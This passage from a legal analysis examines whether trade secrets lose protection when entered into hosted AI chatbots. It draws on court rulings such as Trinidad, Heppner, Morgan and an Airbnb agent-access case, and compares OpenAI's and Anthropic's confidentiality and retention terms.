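Her description of the secrets was also vague. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* presents the case partly as a lesson in specificity, alongside others in which courts rejected broad labels. But the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Tigar, held in Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech (2025) that a plaintiff suing under federal law need not identify its secrets with particularity before the parties begin exchanging evidence. Vagueness alone might therefore not have ended Trinidad's case in January.

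The vagueness of Trinidad's description would probably have ended the case later. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) summarises *NEXT Payment Solutions v. CLEAResult*, in which the Seventh Circuit rejected claims to software secrets because the owner had described what its program did and not how it did it. "Autonomous multi-agent collaboration" has the same defect. Without knowing what the secret is, a court can't easily tell which parts of it the owner typed into a chatbot. The turbine-coating company would be in a better position because it could list its temperatures, hold times and gas flows and compare them with the engineer's prompt.

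Trinidad may also have published some of the material. She defended her copyright claim by relying on her online publications of her work, and elsewhere she complained that the theft of her "published innovations" had forced her to keep other methods undocumented. If the publications contained the frameworks at issue, they would have ended secrecy even if she had never used ChatGPT. Judge Tigar did not use the publications against her trade secret claim, so the ruling doesn't depend on them. But the possibility of earlier publication makes her case a poor guide to cases where the owner's only disclosure was a prompt.

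The cases also differ in when the secret came into being. Trinidad made her frameworks in conversation with ChatGPT, so OpenAI's servers held whatever she developed there from the beginning. The company had guarded the furnace settings for years before the engineer pasted them, and a court deciding whether it took reasonable measures could weigh those years of care against one lapse. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) treats Trinidad's situation as the more instructive warning, because using an AI tool to create something valuable can undermine the owner's ability to protect it. Under the judge's reasoning, a new process worked out in a consumer chat might never become a trade secret, which is a concern for companies that now do much of their research with hosted models.

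Because Trinidad had no lawyer, the judge also heard few of the arguments that a company would make. Nobody cited *Fourtek* to argue that a limited disclosure for business reasons can leave a secret intact, or compared ChatGPT with email and cloud storage. Trinidad might have lost even with those arguments, but later judges have less reason to follow a ruling on a point that was barely contested, and a district court's decision does not bind them in any case.

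### A claim against a rival

Trinidad sued the provider, which had received the information directly from her, whereas most trade secret owners sue a former employee or a competitor. The rival in the earlier example, which bribes a technician for the coating settings, could now cite *Trinidad* as well as *Monsanto* to argue that the settings had stopped being secret before the bribe.

But the ruling fits those facts less well. OpenAI could say that Trinidad had given it the material and that it had promised her nothing. The briber can say neither, and learned nothing from the prompt. Ropes & Gray draw a related distinction, writing that information someone scrapes, extracts or reconstructs without authorisation may still support a claim. A judge who wanted to rule against the briber could read *Trinidad* as deciding only what a user may demand from a provider, though Judge Tigar did not limit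 his reasoning that way.

### The broad and narrow readings

An IPWatchdog article reads the ruling broadly. It argues that *Trinidad* and *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 decision on whether a defendant's chats with Claude were privileged, together establish that the law does not protect confidential information shared with a public AI platform. It predicts that courts will make no special exemptions for AI. The article leaves open what effect an enterprise licence would have, but says there is legal support for counting one as a reasonable measure.

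Foley Hoag reads the case more cautiously, as showing that developing or sharing information on an AI platform without contractual confidentiality may destroy trade secret status. The firm adds that the risk is "not universal", because many enterprise versions include confidentiality terms and large customers can sometimes negotiate their own. An even narrower reading would limit the case to plaintiffs who, like Trinidad, alleged neither a duty of confidentiality nor any precautions.

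The text gives some support to both sides. Trinidad's failure to allege any reasonable measures was enough to defeat her claim without *Monsanto*, which favours the narrowest reading. But the judge also wrote that her right was extinguished because she had disclosed the secret, and he gave her acceptance of the terms as the reason he could not find a trade secret. On that reasoning, a careful user of the same consumer account might lose too, even if she had told nobody else and kept her notes in a safe.

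Foley Hoag's reading seems the best of these because it follows Judge Tigar's use of *Monsanto*, including the condition that the recipient owes no duty, and does not extend the ruling to contracts he never considered. IPWatchdog's comparison with telling the whole world has much less support, because he did not find that Trinidad's frameworks had become generally known or that any other user could get them from ChatGPT. He also did not address training settings, so the ruling leaves open whether a consumer who had switched training off would be in a better position.

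### Since the ruling

Trinidad had 30 days to appeal. Public sources up to December 2026 show no appeal and no later decision that cites or distinguishes the order, but they may omit filings on the court's docket. In a different trade secret case against OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

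Some specialists have paid the ruling more attention than others. WilmerHale's lawyers left it out of the six decisions they chose for their bulletin on January and February 2026, perhaps only because they thought it an easy case. By June, Collings (2026) could refer to a growing body of law on the subject in *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, but wrote only that putting proprietary information into public AI tools "may undermine" protection, not that it ends it.

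Judges in the same district have continued to protect confidential information in disputes involving AI. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) covers Capconvert v. Brown, in which an employer obtained a temporary order barring a former employee and his new company from using its information or AI tools built with it. In July 2026 a magistrate judge found that both had violated the order by continuing to run AI agents that they had developed with the employer's information or that could still access it. Because the dispute was about compliance with the order, it did not settle whether an owner forfeits a secret by typing it into a hosted model.

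## Whether an AI service is a tool or a third party

Judge Tigar assumed in *Trinidad* that a person who types into ChatGPT shares the text with OpenAI, and Trinidad did not argue otherwise. This assumption is the second premise of the argument for forfeiture, and public sources show no trade secret case in which an owner has contested it. Judges in other areas of law, however, have had to decide whether an AI service is a tool or a third party. On February 10, 2026, two federal courts seemed to give opposite answers. A judge in New York treated Claude, Anthropic's model, as a third party, while one in Michigan wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons".

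Both cases were about what one side in a lawsuit may withhold from the other. American courts make the parties hand over relevant documents, with two main exceptions. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on the evidence or a draft argument. A party can lose either protection by showing the material to the wrong person, which lawyers call waiver. Waiver closely resembles trade secret forfeiture, though the waiver rules for privilege and work product differ.

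### The Heppner ruling

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors in the public company GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and hiring lawyers, he used Claude to prepare his defence. His lawyers had not suggested this. He gave Claude some information he had learned from his lawyers, had it write reports on what he might argue, and later shared the contents with them. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

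In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither exception protected the documents. He said that the privilege claim failed on the sole ground that Claude is not a lawyer, and he also held that the exchanges were not confidential. He found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, because Heppner said he had used Claude to talk to his lawyers. But Heppner had acted on his own, so the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff added that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it.

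Rakoff's finding on confidentiality is the one that matters for trade secrets. He based it partly on Heppner's use of an outside platform and partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which told users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He reasoned that a user who had agreed to this could not reasonably expect confidentiality. In a footnote, he applied the same reasoning to information Heppner had received from his lawyers. Even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

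For Rakoff, it was enough that the policy allowed Anthropic to read the exchanges and train on them. He did not ask whether anyone there had read them, or whether Heppner had turned training off. A rival of the turbine-coating company could make the same argument if the engineer had used a consumer account with similar terms. The argument would be much weaker if the account's terms forbade training and disclosure.

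Judge Rakoff denied work product protection for a different reason. He read the Second Circuit's decisions as protecting only material that a lawyer prepares or requests, and Heppner had acted alone. Rakoff did not decide whether giving work product to an AI service waives the protection, so his ruling does not conflict with the Michigan ruling on that point. Some summaries, including one in the National Law Review, nevertheless say that Heppner waived the protection by submitting the material to Claude.

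Rakoff also considered the argument that typing into Claude is like using a cloud-based word processor and is therefore not a communication. He answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged, and that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which nobody can have with Claude. These are good answers about privilege, but they don't carry over to trade secrets. Privilege exists only where a client has communicated with a lawyer. A client who has only used software has no privilege to protect, so the comparison hurt Heppner. A trade secret requires no relationship, and the coating company had its furnace settings before it told anyone about them. If its engineer has only used software, the company still hasn't told anyone, so the same comparison would help it.

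### Criticism of the ruling, and a defence

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer. They argue that by also addressing confidentiality, he made a client's rights depend on terms that few users read and none negotiate. Lawyers and companies already keep privileged documents on cloud services without losing privilege, as long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential, and the American Bar Association has extended its guidance on such services to lawyers' use of generative AI. Since many cloud services have terms similar to Anthropic's, the ruling could expose almost anything a client drafts online.

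Critics also accuse Rakoff of inconsistency, because he treats Claude as software when he asks whether Heppner had a professional relationship with it, but as a person with whom Heppner shared his secrets when he asks about confidentiality. Yet a document may be held on the same servers and protected by the same safeguards whether the user stores it or asks a model about it.

The technical point is right and is probably the best reply to the second premise. The engineer's page of settings is no more exposed in a chat window than in an upload box on the same system, even if a conversational interface makes typing feel like telling someone. What the provider may do with the page afterwards is a separate matter.

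Curl and Kshirsagar's legal comparisons are less useful to a trade secret owner. They cite a 2024 Second Circuit decision that a user still had a reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in his emails despite Google's terms. A person can have such an expectation without taking any particular precautions, but a trade secret owner must take reasonable measures to protect the secret. Reading a provider's terms before handing over valuable process data is not much to ask of a company. Curl and Kshirsagar want courts to consider, among other things, whether the user took reasonable steps to keep the material confidential. Trade secret law already requires such steps, and choosing a provider with suitable terms is one of the most obvious, so the contract would still matter under their test.

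*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) is the most detailed defence of the ruling. It replies to Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts. They had argued that telling a third party ends privilege because that person might testify, be forced to produce the information, or choose to pass it on, and that Claude can do none of these things. The paper argues that Claude carries a risk of further disclosure if Anthropic trains on users' text, because a later model might reproduce a distinctive passage for someone else. It adds that a system with memory across conversations might functionally recall what a user typed, and that a court might compel disclosure of that text. McCormack and Klapper had compared training with how Microsoft and Google improve their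 cloud services, but had not fully addressed whether those practices could reveal one customer's text to another.

This makes training the main difference between a chatbot and a cloud drive, which seems correct. But Langan and colleagues claim only that the risk is hard to call zero, and accept that it might be small enough to be reasonable. A small risk may matter for privilege, which courts construe narrowly, but it does not show that the furnace settings have become generally known. McCormack and Klapper consider the model but overlook the company that runs it. Claude cannot testify, but a provider has employees who can, and it keeps records that a court can order it to produce.

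### Two rulings for people without lawyers

In the Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit against Gilbarco and Vontier. The companies demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, arguing that using ChatGPT had waived any work product protection. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti rejected the demand. He wrote that a person without a lawyer can claim the protection and loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it into an adversary's hands. He added that generative AI programs are tools, "even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background", and agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would destroy work product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment.

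The sentence about tools carried little weight in the decision, though an owner who wants to deny the second premise will certainly quote it. Patti had already rejected the demand because it came too late and the information was neither discoverable nor relevant. He did not discuss OpenAI's terms or how it handles prompts, and he did not treat ChatGPT as private for every purpose. In a footnote, he mentioned that the companies had no evidence that Warner had uploaded documents marked confidential, which suggests that he would have taken such an upload seriously.

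Seven weeks later, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave similar protection to Archie Morgan, who was suing over discrimination in Colorado and also had no lawyer. She accepted that public AI services collect users' data for training, but did not think this removes every expectation of privacy. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through another company's systems, and doubted that everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. She drew on Fourth Amendment cases about government searches, including *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that people can have a privacy interest in information that a third party holds. She also thought it reasonable to expect some privacy from chatbots because their designers make them inviting to confide in.

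Braswell gave two reasons for not following *Heppner*. That was a criminal case, whereas the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, whereas Morgan represented himself. But Braswell wrote that using an AI service technically discloses information to a third party, so on the second premise she was closer to Rakoff than to Patti. In her view, the protection survives because the information is very unlikely to reach an adversary unless legal process compels its release.

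### Why work product survives and privilege does not

Attorney-client privilege and work product protection have different purposes. Privilege lets clients speak frankly to their lawyers, but it keeps evidence from the court. A client who tells an outsider what the lawyer said has given up the confidentiality that justified withholding that evidence. Work product protection stops one side in a lawsuit from using the other's preparation. If a litigant shows a draft argument to a friend, the opponent is no better off, so there is no reason to end the protection. Patti quoted *United States v. AT&T*, a 1980 decision in which an appeals court said that voluntary disclosure to a third person will generally waive privilege but should not by itself waive work product protection.

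If trade secret law followed the work product rule, the engineer's prompt would forfeit protection only if it was likely to reveal the settings to a competitor. This approach has some support, because trade secret law also protects information against a particular group of people. The federal definition measures secrecy by what those who could profit from the information know. An AI provider with no interest in coating turbine parts therefore seems a harmless recipient.

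But the sentence from *Monsanto* that Judge Tigar applied makes protection depend on what the recipient owes the owner, not on how likely the recipient is to tell a rival. In this respect trade secret law is closer to privilege, and the requirement of reasonable measures strengthens the resemblance, since the owner must have behaved as if confidentiality mattered. Trade secret law is more lenient in one way, because an owner can share a secret with a supplier under an NDA for purely commercial reasons, whereas sharing a lawyer's advice with the same supplier would usually waive privilege. When the provider has not promised confidentiality, *Warner* and *Morgan* help the owner less than their language suggests. They would help most before a judge willing to follow *Fourtek*, where the Fifth Circuit considered how limited the disclosure had been and did not insist on a duty of confidentiality.

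### What judges require for confidential documents

Judges have been stricter when the text belongs to the other side. A protective order limits what parties to a lawsuit may do with each other's confidential documents, which often contain trade secrets. The one in *Morgan* mentioned trade secrets by name and prohibited nearly all disclosure. Morgan had apparently put some of V2X's confidential information into an AI system. V2X wanted to know which one, and Braswell ordered him to name it within ten days. She wrote that sending such information to a provider that stores it in its own databases, or for its own purposes, might violate the existing order. Morgan could use AI without losing protection for his own thinking, but V2X's documents needed more safeguards.

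Morgan had proposed allowing AI tools that operate in a "secure, closed-circuit environment". Braswell thought this mostly addressed unauthorised access, which is a different problem from what the provider itself does with the text. Turret Labs had failed for a similar reason when it pointed to its guarded servers. Morgan's wording would also have excluded services whose terms permit training or human review, but she found this part too limited and vague. She thought V2X had written its own proposal to fit its existing contracts with AI providers. She replaced both with a clause that Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls the most detailed framework of those it covers. Under it, a party can put confidential information into an AI tool only on these conditions:

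- The provider's contract prohibits it from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model.
- The contract also prohibits disclosure to third parties, except where the service cannot work without it, and those third parties must accept obligations at least as protective as the order's.
- The party can have the confidential information deleted on request.
- The party keeps written documentation of these contractual protections.

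The first condition could forbid all storage or only storage for training. The second reading seems better because a right to deletion would be nearly pointless if the provider could never store anything. This reading would also allow short-lived logs that a provider keeps to detect abuse. The clause also doesn't mention review by the provider's staff, which an owner of furnace settings might care about just as much.

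Braswell acknowledged that these conditions rule out most, if not all, mainstream free or cheap AI tools, and that they would most hurt people without lawyers, who are unlikely to be able to buy enterprise accounts. She imposed them anyway, citing "real risks" from tools that persistently collect and store data.

Five days earlier, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further, restricting the use of AI tools even with documents that were not confidential. People living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City were suing companies that had owned it. An earlier order already limited confidential documents, in practice, to "closed" AI tools, which keep the data secure and do not use it to train models for anyone outside the case. At the companies' request, the court extended these restrictions to everything the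 parties produced.

Oddly, the residents may post a non-confidential document on a public website but may not paste it into an open chatbot. When they pointed out that a chatbot could do no more harm than a website, the court replied that AI tools offer a "centralized repository" that makes information available to the public on a new scale. That is a poor description of a hosted model, since other users cannot look up a prompt. The court had no expert evidence. Its stronger reason was that nobody can practically claw back a document once a provider has used it to improve a model, a point the residents never directly answered. The court also tied its decision to the risks of this case. The documents came from the chemical industry, which counts as critical infrastructure, and some of the companies had to comply with European privacy law.

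### When an agent can open the folder

On December 2, 2026, another judge in the same district had to decide whether a person can submit documents to an AI tool without uploading them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Airbnb was suing Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, over trademarks. The protective order required anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete the material and that the tool was secure and closed to unauthorised people. Tillman kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his hard drive and gave a Codex workspace connected to his ChatGPT account permission to open it. He gave no certification and told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded."

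Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that Tillman had nonetheless submitted the files. At a conference in September, she had said she could not see, "under any read of the English language", how giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents was not submitting them. Tillman had also conceded that Codex reviewed a confidential expert report. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files out of his AI tools' reach and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with it.

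Wieland's reading fits the technology. When an agent on a laptop relies on a hosted model, it has to send the model the text to be analysed, so a file's contents can reach the provider while the file stays on the disk. This could be a bigger problem for the coating company than a pasted page, because an agent with access to the engineer's project folder may send material that the engineer would never have chosen to share. But giving the agent access to a folder discloses nothing until the agent reads something in it. Wieland was interpreting the word "submit" in a court order, whereas a judge deciding a trade secret claim would have more reason to check the agent's logs to see which files it had opened.

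Robinson also reports that Tillman's account was at the Business level or higher throughout the federal case. He said he could delete his own copies but could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. Ordinary business customers cannot inspect those systems either, so they have to rely on what the provider promises in its contract.

Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*, written before this ruling, noted that *Morgan* and *Jeffries* did not settle what would happen to a party who broke an AI restriction. In this case, Tillman bore the consequences, and Airbnb kept the protection of the order. A trade secret owner whose own engineer pastes the secret into an AI service is in a different position, because the person who may have been careless works for the owner.

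### Recording services and the vendor's own purposes

Wiretapping law has a more direct test for when a technology supplier becomes a third party. California's Invasion of Privacy Act restricts eavesdropping on private conversations, and companies that supply recording technology often argue that they are merely extensions of their customers. Otter.ai sells an assistant that records and transcribes online meetings. People it had recorded sued, alleging that it did so without their consent and used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it acted only for the account holder or meeting host.

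In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California let the main wiretapping and privacy claims against Otter proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she found it plausible, on the facts alleged, that Otter had kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Otter was an eavesdropper and not just the host's service provider. The judge decided only that these claims could go forward, and nobody has yet had to prove what Otter did, so Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling when it describes it as a holding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she also dismissed the computer-hacking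 claims and several narrower privacy claims, with permission to amend.

An earlier case about phone orders to Domino's followed similar reasoning. ConverseNow, which handled the calls, had advertised a "self-learning system" that processed millions of live conversations a month. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the court declined to treat ConverseNow as a mere extension of Domino's because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the company used callers' data to improve its own services. Courts disagree on how far to extend this reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* reports that some treat AI vendors like tape recorders, while others count a vendor as an eavesdropper if it has the right or ability to use the data, even if it never does.

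A hosted model can be a tool while its provider is a third party. The same could be true of a tape recorder. A company that tapes its own board meeting has told nobody what was said. If the recorder's manufacturer receives a copy of every tape and may use it to develop new products, the recorder is still a tool, but the manufacturer now has the information too.

### The test these cases suggest

Most of these judges considered whether the provider could use the text for its own purposes. Rakoff relied on a policy that allowed training and disclosure, Braswell required a contract that ruled them out, and Lee considered the allegation that Otter had used the recordings to build its own products. Only Patti thought it enough that ChatGPT is not a person. If courts applied this test to trade secrets, they would treat a provider that may use a prompt only to run the service much like a cloud storage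 company, but they would treat one that may also train on the prompt as someone the owner had told the secret.

Some accounts fall in between, such as those where the user has switched training off but the provider keeps the right to review flagged conversations. This review serves the provider's interests, but it also keeps the service running safely. Email and storage companies check for abuse too. Treating such review alone as disclosure to a third party would be harsh.

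A court would also have to decide whether to look at what the provider was allowed to do with the data or what it actually did. The provider's rights seem more important in deciding whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, because an owner choosing a service can read the terms but cannot know how the provider will later behave. Actual use matters more in deciding whether the information is still secret.

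On this test, the second premise can't be separated from the third, which concerns the provider's duty of confidentiality, because a judge would have to read the contract to decide either. An owner whose contract limits the provider to running the service and requires confidentiality has a good argument under either label, since the owner has either used a tool or told someone who must keep the secret. The label matters most when the terms neither let the provider use the text nor require the provider to keep it confidential. An owner would then want to rely on Patti's sentence about tools.

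None of these rulings decides a trade secret claim, and a judge hearing one might depart from them for several reasons. Courts keep privilege narrow because it hides evidence from them, which is not a concern when a rival who bribed a technician argues that the secret was already lost. In wiretapping cases, the people suing usually did not choose the recording service, whereas the coating company's engineer chose the chatbot. The judges who wrote protective orders were setting conditions in advance for somebody else's documents, so they could be cautious. Trade secret law requires only that the owner's precautions were reasonable in hindsight, not that they were the safest available. All the AI rulings came from trial courts, and four of the judges were magistrates, so other courts are free to disagree.

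A protective order could still become evidence in a trade secret case. Suppose the coating company, in an earlier lawsuit, had persuaded a judge to bar its opponents from putting its furnace settings into any AI service that trains on inputs. It would then have trouble explaining why it let its own engineers paste the same settings into consumer accounts.

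## What the providers' contracts promise

The third premise of the argument for forfeiture is that the provider owes the user no duty of confidentiality. Judge Tigar assumed this in *Trinidad* without examining OpenAI's terms. The terms for ordinary ChatGPT accounts mostly support the premise, but it is wrong as a general statement about business accounts, because OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers in writing to keep their information confidential. Those promises have exceptions, and since June 2026 the protection an Anthropic customer gets has also depended on which model it uses.

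### Five promises that are easy to confuse

A provider that calls its service private may have promised any of the following:

- to keep the text confidential, which means not disclosing it or using it for anything outside the agreed purpose
- not to train models on the text
- to delete the text after a certain time
- to let only certain staff read the text, or nobody
- to pass the text only to certain outsiders, such as subcontractors

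A provider can make one of these promises without the others. A provider that promised only to delete prompts after 30 days could sell them before then, and if it promised only not to train on them, its engineers could still read the furnace settings and describe them to someone at a rival company. The promise of confidentiality matters most for the third premise, since the test in *Monsanto* is whether the recipient has an obligation to protect the information.

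OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern free and individual paid ChatGPT accounts, while its Services Agreement governs ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and other business services. Anthropic similarly divides its customers between its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and its *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI, consumer | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
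| Date | Effective January 1, 2026 | Version of May 2025 | Effective October 8, 2025 | Effective June 17, 2025 |
| Confidentiality | No promise | Yes | No promise | Yes, expressly covering prompts and answers |
| No training | Only if the user opts out | Yes, unless the customer agrees to it | Only if the user opts out, and not for feedback or flagged chats | Yes, unless the customer opts in |
| Limited retention | No period in the terms | Deletion within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | Set out in separate policies | Destruction on request, with exceptions |
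| Limited human access | No limit in the terms | People who need to know | No limit in the terms | People who need to know |
| Limited disclosure | No limit in the terms | Affiliates, staff, contractors and agents under similar duties, or as the law requires | No limit in the terms | Employees, agents and advisers under similar duties, or as the law requires |

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that OpenAI updated its Services Agreement on December 1, 2025. A current customer should therefore check the clauses discussed here against its own copy. Anthropic's date also comes from ConductAtlas. Both companies add data processing addenda to their business contracts, but OpenAI's applies when a customer processes personal data, and furnace settings are not personal data.

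Google and Microsoft divide their customers in much the same way, and both train on consumer chats by default. In recent years, Google Cloud's general terms and Microsoft's standard customer agreement have both classed customers' data as confidential information. Microsoft's agreement has protected that data until it is deleted from the service, which seems adequate because Microsoft would then have no copy left to disclose.

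### Consumer accounts and the training switch

OpenAI's consumer terms let the company use what people type to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services, and to comply with the law, enforce its policies and keep the services safe. The terms contain no confidentiality clause. Users keep ownership of their prompts, but owning information does not make it secret, as Judge Tigar told Trinidad.

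An owner might still argue for an implied duty of confidentiality, as Neuron did when it said that investors are expected to keep pitches private. This is harder to argue under OpenAI's terms, which state that they contain the entire agreement between the user and OpenAI, and that the privacy policy is not part of them. The terms also disclaim any warranty that content will be secure, along with warranties based on trade usage. Disclaiming a warranty isn't quite the same as refusing a duty of confidentiality, so the argument is not hopeless. But a company that typed its furnace settings into this account would be asking a judge to add a promise of confidentiality to a contract that is complete by its own terms.

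The opt-out clause covers using content "to train our models", but the clause before it allows OpenAI to use content to develop and improve its services. Read literally, these clauses let OpenAI keep using an opted-out user's content for other improvements, such as having employees study conversations to see where the product goes wrong. The user also gets no promise about whom OpenAI may disclose the content to.

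Even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic will train on material that the user sends as feedback or that its systems flag for safety review. Rating an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the related conversation part of the feedback. An engineer who had switched training off could therefore release the coating settings for training by giving an answer a thumbs-down because the suggested cycle was too long.

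Under the DTSA, however, a person can misappropriate a secret by using it in breach of a duty to limit its use, even without a wider duty to keep it secret. If a provider tells users that it will not train on their chats once they opt out, and then trains on them anyway, it has arguably broken such a duty, and the user may have a claim. The opt-out does much less to satisfy *Monsanto*, because a provider that may not train on a secret can still be free to disclose it to others. The opt-out is better understood as a precaution that makes a leak through the model less likely and that the owner can point to in court.

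Leaving the training setting on can also hurt the owner's case. When Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats, existing users had to choose whether to allow it by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A user who allowed training would find it hard to claim ignorance. Consumer terms also keep changing. PPC Land reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy expanded its rules on sharing data with third parties when Claude acts as an agent, and that the changes applied only to consumer accounts.

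### What the business contracts leave out

On a business account, the engineer's page counts as the company's confidential information as soon as it reaches Anthropic, even if no one has marked it confidential. Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Anthropic must protect the page with at least reasonable care and is responsible for what its employees, agents and advisers do with it. OpenAI's agreement imposes similar duties. These clauses match most of the conditions Judge Braswell set in *Morgan* for a party to put confidential documents into an AI tool.

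The main exceptions concern misuse. OpenAI may use business customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. If it considers content abusive, it may keep that content after the contract ends. If it has also suspended or terminated the customer's access, it may share information related to the content where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. This permission to share overrides the rest of the agreement, including the confidentiality clause. A coating company is unlikely to trigger it, but a pesticide maker or a firm that tests networks for security flaws has more reason to worry, because its legitimate secrets may look like preparations for an attack.

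Both business contracts also let the provider use feedback freely. Their wording does not make clear whether rating a response makes the whole conversation count as feedback, as it does on Anthropic's consumer service. Vinti and Choy warn that broad vendor rights over "feedback" and "improvements" can weaken an owner's exclusive control, and they advise companies to define those terms narrowly.

Subcontractors cause less difficulty. OpenAI may share confidential information with contractors only if they need it and have accepted confidentiality obligations at least as strict as its own. Employers routinely share secrets with suppliers' subcontractors on similar terms. Outside services that the customer connects cause more difficulty. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a user who enables an app authorises OpenAI to send relevant content to the app's operator, which handles it under the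 operator's own terms. If the engineer connects a scheduling tool to ChatGPT and the tool receives the furnace settings, OpenAI's promise doesn't bind the tool's operator, so the company would have to find a duty of confidentiality in the operator's contract.

Sharing a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that a user can build and load with documents) is riskier. A builder who shares one gives OpenAI an irrevocable worldwide licence to display and distribute its contents and make them available to other users, who may copy and display any contents that appear in the GPT's answers. These service terms override the business agreement where the two conflict. So if the coating company's engineer publicly shares a GPT loaded with the process manual, the company has come close to publishing the manual, and its enterprise contract probably won't help. Sharing the GPT with three colleagues should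 be different because they already owe the company confidentiality, but the licence as written doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A customer can also waive the provider's promise not to train on its content. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a company that turns on "Development Partner Mode" lets Anthropic use the company's content in connection with Anthropic's products, including to train models. An administrator could turn the mode on without asking the engineers whose work is in the prompts.

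How long the duty lasts also matters. BladeRoom lost its verdict when a court read its confidentiality clause as ending after two years. Anthropic's confidentiality clause expressly survives the end of the contract. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also provided that confidentiality obligations would continue. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement instead lists the clauses that survive, and the confidentiality clause is not among them.

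The omission may not matter much. OpenAI has to delete the customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, subject to exceptions, and the clause limiting OpenAI to the rights it needs to deliver the service survives. The agreement also preserves accrued obligations, so the customer could argue that a duty concerning information already handed over had accrued before the contract ended. These are good arguments, but a judge who reads contracts as literally as the Ninth Circuit did in *BladeRoom* might reject them. A company whose settings will still be valuable in 2050 should ask for an explicit survival clause.

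### Zero data retention and the newest models

Companies with valuable secrets tend to ask for zero data retention first. OpenAI offers it to API customers that it has approved and that accept additional requirements. People with consumer accounts cannot get it.

Even a customer approved for zero retention may have data stored, because some features work only by storing it. OpenAI says zero retention does not cover features such as uploaded files, saved conversations, searchable document collections and jobs that customise a model, and it keeps most of this data until the customer deletes it. A coating company with zero retention for its prompts could still have its whole process manual stored in a document collection on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

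OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular customers and models with advance written notice. In one version, it keeps the content in encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it. In another, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content its classifiers flag and have people review it.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and began keeping all the model's prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated, and they could not opt out. Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention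 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company predicted that the decision would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

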